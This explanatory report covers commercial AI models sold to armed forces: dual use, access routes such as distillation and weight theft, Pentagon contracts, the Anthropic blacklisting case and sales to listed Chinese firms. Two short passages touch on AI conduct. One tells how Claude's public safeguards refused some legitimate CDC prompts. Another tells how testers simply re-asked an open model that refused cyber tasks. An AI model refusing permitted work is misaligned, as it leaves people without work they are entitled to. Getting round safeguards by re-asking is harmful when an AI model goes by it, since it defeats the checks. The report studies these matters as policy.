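# Commercial military AI: how general-purpose AI providers sell capabilities that competitors and adversaries can also use

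## What makes a general-purpose AI model a military good?

Commercial military AI is AI that private companies develop for the open market and also supply to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its best-known products are general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, which are programs trained on broad data that can do many tasks, such as writing code, analysing images and summarising reports. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Companies sell general-purpose models to businesses, governments and individuals in many countries, so an army's rivals can often get the same models it buys.

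Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, has both civilian and military uses. Office workers use it to draft emails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested versions of Claude on finding and exploiting software flaws for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic announced versions for intelligence analysis and threat assessment, which were already running at agencies that handle classified material. In a statement of 26 February, Anthropic (2026) also listed operational planning and cyber operations as uses. The Pentagon has since broken with the company over contract terms, though civilians can still buy Claude. A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds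 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

A finished model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the model as a network of simple processing units, in which each weight is the strength of a connection between units. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing by comparison, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run and alter the model.

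A developer can keep a model's weights private and still sell access to the model. The model stays on the provider's computers, and customers use it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone may download the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. It takes less computing than pre-training, so a hospital or an army can have a specialised model without paying to train a new one from scratch. Some providers, including OpenAI, let customers fine-tune models through the API without giving them the weights.

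### Dual use without a dividing line

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, bases this definition on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Typical items on export-control lists help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, however, Bego (2026) calls the term somewhat ill-defined and treats dual use as a spectrum, with commercial cloud services near one end and drone targeting near the other.

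For many dual-use goods, regulators can look for a property that separates the sensitive version from the ordinary one. Most workshops need only moderate precision from a computer-controlled machine tool, for example, but some weapons parts require much more, so a government can set a precision threshold, require a licence for tools above it and leave the rest of the trade alone. The threshold is imperfect because some civilian manufacturers also need the more precise tools, but inspectors can check whether a tool exceeds it, and toolmakers can build separate models above and below it.

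The nearest equivalent tried for AI is the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected in *Mind the Gap* that computing is a poor guide to capability, because developers have built equally capable replicas of large models with less computing. Even a perfect measure of this kind would only separate strong models from weak ones, without distinguishing military abilities from civilian ones.

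Software rules are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. CFG points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's regulation on dual-use exports both cover software made specifically for developing weapons but exclude software that is generally available to the public. A general-purpose model can help develop weapons even if it was made for other purposes and is sold to the public.

Code analysis shows why defensive and offensive abilities are hard to separate. Suppose a user uploads a program and types "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses as an example. The user may own the program and want to repair it, or may have taken it from someone else and want a way in. Either way, the model has to read the code, trace how it behaves on unusual input, and find the input that makes it fail. The request need not reveal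 the user's purpose. If the developer trained the ability out of the model, both defenders and attackers would lose it.

OpenAI tries to divide security work between two models. GPT-5.5 handles code review and malware analysis for vetted defenders, while a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber handles riskier jobs such as penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break into a system to prove that its flaws are real. But OpenAI recommends the variant only when GPT-5.5 still refuses authorised work. This suggests that the models differ more in who may use them and for what than in what they are able to do.

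The first layers of an image-processing model might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces or objects. A model that counts lorries in aerial photographs for a haulage firm could share nearly all of these layers with one that counts them for an artillery staff. The two users differ in which lorries they look for and what they do after finding them. Bego points out that even drone targeting software, which looks purely military, is similar to systems an oil or gas company could use to monitor remote installations.

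The evidence on general-purpose models is thinner here than for code. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a suggestion that images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield and find targets, but this is a proposal, not a fielded system. Intelligence summaries are also hard to separate from targeting. Scientific American observed that nobody at Anthropic could say precisely where Claude's analytical work ends and targeting begins.

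Separate military versions do exist, including Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the launch of ChatGPT Mil in August 2026 for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that models cannot do tasks outside their training data, so companies have to fine-tune them on military data. They argue too that a narrow model built for one military purpose does that task better.

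An army can keep its own data separate from the commercial product, so a rival who buys the public model does not get them. Anthropic said that Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified material, understands intelligence documents better, is more skilled in certain languages and dialects, and interprets cybersecurity data better. But these improvements are adjustments to a general ability to read, reason and write, which the public product already has. A rival with its own documents and languages can make its own adjustments.

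### Four routes to the same capability

Someone other than the intended customer can get a model's capability by buying it lawfully, training another model on its outputs, stealing its weights, or downloading them if they have been published. It matters a great deal to the supplier whether it can later cut off that access.

The simplest route is lawful sale, in which the company sells access to a rival, or to a firm that works for the rival, as ordinary business. As long as the model stays behind an API, the company can end this at any time by closing the account, withdrawing the model or tightening the safeguards for all users at once. The customer keeps what it has already made, such as finished software or a list of flaws in someone's network, but gets nothing new.

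A rival can also copy a model through ordinary access, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process called distillation. As Khlaaf and colleagues stress, this requires only API access, not the weights. A provider that notices can cut off further answers, but it cannot take back the model the rival has already trained. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot by itself carry the rival past the frontier.

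Someone who steals a model has the model itself, so the developer can't cut off their access. The thief can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, and the developer can only try to protect the next version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, though research indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, since neither thief nor victim has much reason to announce one.

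When a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, everyone gets access to them at once. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep running and sharing it. Monitoring use, banning users and withdrawing the model all require control over access, and AISI says developers permanently lose these options after release. Here too, the developer can withhold only weights it has not yet published.

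### Advantage from access and advantage from use

Military advantage is relative. If two armies buy the same model at the same time and on the same terms, both may plan faster, but the purchase alone gives neither an advantage over the other. A state gains an advantage from a commercial model only to the extent that it gets the model earlier, has better access to it or uses it better than its rivals do.

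Earlier access is the easiest of these to measure. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. By these comparisons, open models are 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

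The figure has limits. AISI regards the network exercises as the weaker evidence because it has few of them, and warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the jump that two newer closed models made in April 2026. A later British and American test supports that caution. The Decoder reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the test but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. The lag of open models is also only a proxy for the lag of states. It estimates how long it takes before anyone can download a capability, but a particular rival may buy, build or steal it sooner.

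The value of a lead of only a few months depends on whether the leading state can use it to gain a lasting advantage. AISI treats the gap as time to prepare, because defenders with the better model can repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool, and the repairs will still be in place after the lead is gone.

Better access means having a stronger or less restricted model than others can get. For example, Claude Gov refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI offers security teams more capable or more permissive models through an invite-only programme. But a permissive model gives less of an advantage when rivals can find one elsewhere. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. When one of these models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

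An army with the best AI contract can still fall behind in how well it uses AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who pays for Claude privately and reports doing in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, gave the official no API access, no way to build agents (software that lets a model carry out tasks on its own) and no link to the official's inbox. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate. Still, the obstacles have little to do with which models the Pentagon may buy, and a foreign officer with an ordinary subscription and fewer restrictions would have been better equipped.

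Bego draws a similar distinction for whole economies, between the races to build the most advanced AI, to spread it and to find applications for it. Bego judges that China and smaller countries are better placed in the races to spread and apply AI than in the race to build it.

### Restrict access or sell widely?

Those who favour restriction want to keep the best models from rivals, guard the weights and use the time before rivals catch up. Anthropic has taken this side. In its February statement, the company said it had acted against its own short-term interest, giving up revenue, to defend America's lead in AI. It was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon and had every reason to stress its loyalty, though giving up revenue is stronger evidence of loyalty than words alone.

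The case for selling widely is based on the dependence it creates. If rivals will have something similar within months, refusing to sell adds little security and sends the customer to a competitor. A country whose ministries and firms run on another country's models has a reason to stay on good terms with that country. The customer's payments also help fund the next model, and the supplier can still cut off access. Bego finds that a growing number of governments worry that overreliance on others for AI leaves them vulnerable, and expects both Washington and Beijing to defend the market positions of their national champions.

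That worry also weakens the argument, because governments that notice their dependence try to reduce it. Some are seeking their own AI even where it costs more or works less well. The Pentagon has moved away from a domestic supplier for a similar reason. Roughly six months after the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Vincent reported that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, had told reporters that relying on a single model was a mistake and that about 90% of the transition away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete. It seems that a customer with good alternatives is not very dependent. A small country may lack those alternatives, but leverage over it does little to hold back a major rival.

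Refusing to sell does not stop a rival from using weights that someone has already published or stolen, and if the rival's own developers are only months behind, it delays them only by those months. A government can also combine selling and restriction by letting its companies sell to allies but not to rivals, provided the companies can tell them apart.

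## What do AI companies sell to armed forces?

Some leading AI companies used to refuse military work. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Until 2025, Google had a similar ban on surveillance and on technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Both companies now build AI for the Pentagon, and Meta has opened its downloadable Llama models to defence users.

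Anthropic has loosened its rules for military customers. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon (US District Court for the Northern District of California). By January 2026, Anthropic's contractual usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

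### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies would develop workflows for AI agents. The Pentagon did not name the missions. Little more became public until September 2026, when The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that it had sued the government to get.

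The four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". But much of what the Pentagon bought was advice. The companies promised to brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it, and provide staff for tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises played out in a meeting room. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

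The Pentagon could also give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, as well as briefings on missions and threats, to guide what they developed. Ordinary subscribers don't receive this information, but they might still get some of the benefit, because the contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. If a company refined its general model rather than a separate military copy, everyone who uses the general model would get those refinements.

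The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts so far have contained little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies. The Pentagon still has a reason to ask them, since nobody else knows much about a model before its release. The arrangement would be more worrying if the Pentagon relied on the forecasts alone, but it also checks finished models. Judge Lin found that the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude themselves before approving it.

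Later amendments expanded what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted most descriptions of the additions. One amendment, dated 27 February 2026, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world. It also has a fully redacted section on "System Oversight". The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence about how those companies oversee their models, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

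### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computing on which other companies' models run, so not all seven are mainly model developers. The Pentagon said the systems would be for "lawful operational use", on networks that hold information up to the secret level.

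The Pentagon offers GenAI.mil for everyday unclassified work. It announced the portal in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for sensitive unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example.

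The department said that 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil in the first five months, and that the portal had cut many tasks "from months to days". The first figure shows how many people have used the portal more than how much they rely on it. Some of the use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a piece of work until they have run it through AI at least once. The department published no measurements with its claim about time savings.

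### What differs from the public product

The best evidence on how a military version differs from the public one concerns Claude Gov, because both sides in the lawsuit described it in court. The biggest difference is who controls the running model. Once Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself either. If the Pentagon wants a newer one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which must be tested before anyone may use it in operations.

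Anthropic can withhold the next version of its model from the Pentagon, but the copy the Pentagon already has will keep working even if Anthropic objects. Anthropic has more control over ordinary API customers because it can close their accounts.

The public version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker system that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot interfere with the model. The usage policy for military customers is therefore only a contractual promise. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

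Government customers also want their own versions of AI models because safeguards built for the general public can obstruct agencies whose job is to study dangerous things. In a non-military case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

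Much less is public about the models on GenAI.mil. In September 2026 Vincent described them as "military-tuned" frontier models. That could mean further training on military documents, or something as light as new standing instructions and fewer refusals. The Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT Mil suggested lighter tuning. The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience" with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for a repeated task), all of which ordinary ChatGPT subscribers have had for years.

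Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, compared the models in use on classified systems. He said that people working on Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform built by the contractor Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael was defending the decision to drop Claude, and the Claude they remembered was probably an older version. A civilian trying the three products might notice the same differences, because they come from the underlying models, which the military and public versions share.

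### The disputed clause on refusals

The Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's models in a document labelled P00003, which updated the company's July 2025 contract (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version of P00003 in a separate document signed on 6 February 2026.

OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the clause. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft, the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But the records request asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the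 lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

The retraction does not prove that OpenAI is right, but OpenAI could be right despite the signed page of 6 February, because the two sides could have signed a later text under the same number. The outlet that published the story is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. The clause may matter less in practice than the argument over it suggests, because "minimal" gives no number to test a model against, and OpenAI could reduce refusals for a military customer without the clause, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

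### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

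Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a status that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that the company was essential to national security. It's hard to see how both could be justified at once, as Judge Lin later pointed out.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two different laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

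That period ended at the start of September, before the move was complete. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the last of the classified work to reach other suppliers by the end of the month. Replacing one model with another is evidently possible, but it took more than half a year, even for a military with a great deal of money and several willing suppliers. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used the model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

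In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited. Martin reported that Michael told CNBC the company was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company in California. The law before her concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or secretly subvert it, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do that. She noted that the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Defense News reported that she blocked both the government-wide ban and the order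 to military contractors.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington instead ruled against Anthropic, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the second law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. But the two courts disagree about the facts. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

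On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. For now, the second label remains in force and Claude remains out of the Pentagon's systems.

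### Who should set the terms?

The government argues first that it should have authority over military decisions because elected leaders and the officers under them answer for those decisions and are bound by law, while a software company is not accountable to voters. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. In an example of this, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

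Another worry is that a company with two red lines today may have five next year, after the army has built its work around the product. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, speaks of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits were based on how Claude behaves and fails, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic considered Claude not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. It objected to surveillance for a different reason, arguing that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law did not foresee, so allowing any lawful use would permit too much. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

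Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the supply-chain law was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The government's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle is weak, because the company cannot reach the model once the Pentagon has it. By the time of Judge Lin's ruling, the government had stopped relying on the claim that it could. The government has a better argument about new versions, since the appeals court said that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and each new version behaves as Anthropic has trained it to. But this is true of every supplier, and the Pentagon can test a new version before adopting it. The government has also since adopted a remedy that applies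 to all suppliers. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June barred them from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

The government can fairly answer that if surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it. That answer is weaker for autonomous weapons, because the question there is partly whether the product can do the job, and a manufacturer normally knows more about that than the buyer. Few people would object to an aircraft maker stating the speed above which its aircraft may break up.

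The Pentagon may not object to limits as such. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had rejected from Anthropic, though differences in wording could be decisive. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, said that the contract records cast doubt on how much such limits restrain the Pentagon.

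Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

### Why the base model is shared

An army could ask for its own model, trained from the start for military work and sold to nobody else. Companies do not routinely offer one, mostly because of the cost. The developer pays for training in full whether it has one customer or a million. If training costs *F* and serving each customer costs *c*, then each of *n* equal customers has to pay *F*/*n* + *c* for the company to break even. The training share, *F*/*n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but an army with a private model is the only customer and has to cover all of *F*.

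Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $500 million. A contract with a ceiling of $200 million would cover less than half of that, and running the model would cost extra. The army would have to pay again when the model fell behind, which might not take long. Michael said that the lead in this industry changes every month or even every week. Fine-tuning a model that other customers have already paid for is far cheaper, and the army gets the next commercial version soon after everyone else.

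Military contracts are also small beside the companies' other sales. A ceiling of $200 million over two years comes to $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). Even if the Pentagon had spent up to the limit, the contract would have been about 0.15% of that revenue. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same sum would have been about 1.8%.

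This compares sizes and doesn't show what Anthropic earned, because the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company by then. It also leaves out sales through contractors such as Palantir, and any later deals, including the other suppliers' agreements of May 2026. Those could be worth much more than the original contracts. But even ten times the ceiling would be only about 1.5% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, so a company in this position will design its models mainly for civilians.

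The Pentagon has more bargaining power over its suppliers than these percentages suggest, because the government can scare away a company's other customers. Anthropic says the supply chain label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract in dispute.

To buy exclusive access to a model, the Pentagon would have to compensate the company for what it lost by not selling to anyone else. For Anthropic, that would be $17 billion in revenue a quarter, minus the cost of serving those customers. That revenue is 680 times the quarterly ceiling of the 2025 contract.

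## Who else can lawfully buy the same models?

Chinese technology groups that the Pentagon accuses of military ties have bought American AI through subsidiaries in Singapore. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent there, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. All three groups also develop AI models, and their parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". OpenAI and Google also supply AI to the Pentagon.

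The two companies confirmed sales to the subsidiaries, but this is not evidence that the Chinese army has used the models. Alibaba denies any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology. Some of the sales may also predate the accusation. Tencent has been on the list since 2025, but the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu only in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), a month before the story appeared.

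### What the 1260H list forbids

The list takes its name from a section of the defence act for 2021, which requires the Pentagon to name Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. At first it was only a "name and shame" tool, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), but Congress has since added penalties. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts to buy from listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy listed companies' products through other suppliers either, although WilmerHale notes an exception for components inside a larger product.

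These rules restrict what the Pentagon buys, but Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) points out that they don't cover purchases by other federal agencies. Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* explains that the list is not a sanctions list and does not prohibit US persons from dealing with the companies on it. A Pentagon supplier may therefore sell AI to Alibaba, even though the Pentagon may not buy Alibaba's cloud services.

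One of the penalties Congress imposed barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies that use the same lobbyists as a listed firm. Oddly, a supplier could therefore lose its Pentagon work for sharing a lobbyist with Alibaba but not for selling Alibaba a language model. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that a federal judge ordered the government on 26 October to stop applying the lobbying rule in Alibaba's case. Alibaba remains on the list while it challenges its designation.

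Being on the list is also weaker evidence of military work than the list's name suggests. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon justified listing Alibaba and Baidu by describing both as indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies and as affiliated with the industry ministry. Neither entry mentions the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whereas the entry for the drone maker CH UAV describes a direct affiliation with it. The Pentagon can list companies without citing a PLA link because the law also covers those that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military ends, and affiliation with the industry ministry can count as contributing.

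The Pentagon may know more than it has published, because the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list. But some courts have been sceptical of its listings. Baptista and Chen report that in August an appeals court found merit in the argument of DJI, the world's largest drone maker, that unclassified records did not support its listing, and sent the case back for reconsideration. That month another court temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company.

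A listing can still lead to restrictions on sales. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* warns that listed companies are more likely to be named "military end-users" by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods. That label limits what Americans may export to them.

### Why the sales were legal

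The 1260H list does not stop the sales. American export controls might have, but at the time they applied to particular companies and places, and Singapore was not restricted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) adds that a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore operates under Singaporean law and can sign contracts that its parent in mainland China cannot.

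Until June 2026 the controls also dealt more with AI chips than with access to models, according to DW. By July the government had restricted a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but it had no general ban on selling AI software to Chinese companies. It has since tightened the chip rules again. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule covers the computing a company needs to train its own model, not the purchase of answers from someone else's.

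Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models in any country. He also argues that export controls remain the main tool for slowing China's progress in AI.

Banning sales to all of Singapore would be a crude way to do this. Many companies use the city because both sides trust it. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each opened an applied AI laboratory there within the past year, while Tencent and other Chinese firms have increased their investments. The government would have to block sales only to Chinese-owned customers, which means finding out who owns each customer.

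### How the companies defend their policies

OpenAI does not allow direct access from mainland China, but it serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

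This defence depends on how well OpenAI can detect misuse, and its record is mixed. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. But by then the suspected copying had already happened. OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it. It said it acted because of Alibaba's suspected conduct, not because Alibaba was on the Pentagon's list, which fits OpenAI's view that nationality alone should not be decisive.

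Google sells its AI services in Hong Kong as well as Singapore, under terms that prohibit distillation. It told the Financial Times that geographical restrictions alone are not enough, because sophisticated users can get around them. That is true, but it is a better argument for checking customers more carefully wherever they are than for a policy based on geography.

Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it argued that China can legally compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. Anthropic feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to improve rival models or to develop applications that end up serving the Chinese military.

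The first part of this argument is about what a company could be forced to do, so it doesn't require evidence that Alibaba or Tencent has helped the army. But a subsidiary that uses a model through an API never has the weights, so China could not force it to hand over the model. China could still demand what the subsidiary had made with the model, such as software, or ask it to query the model for the army. The queries would stop when the provider closed the account.

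An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy could reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and accepted that rivals might win the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic's revenue was then about $1.4 billion a quarter, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been roughly 4% to 5% of a year's revenue at that rate. If the customers moved to OpenAI or Google, Anthropic gave up this revenue without keeping frontier AI from them.

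### Location rules and ownership rules

OpenAI and Google restrict access mainly by customer location. A provider can easily apply such a rule by checking the billing address, the country of registration and the internet address that requests come from. But a multinational company can choose which of its offices signs the contract. The rule also excludes people who pose no obvious danger, such as the staff of a German carmaker's Shanghai office.

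In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership rule to its location rule. Anthropic now bars organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from countries where it does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. It says this includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the ban covers all four countries and was the first of its kind at a major American AI company.

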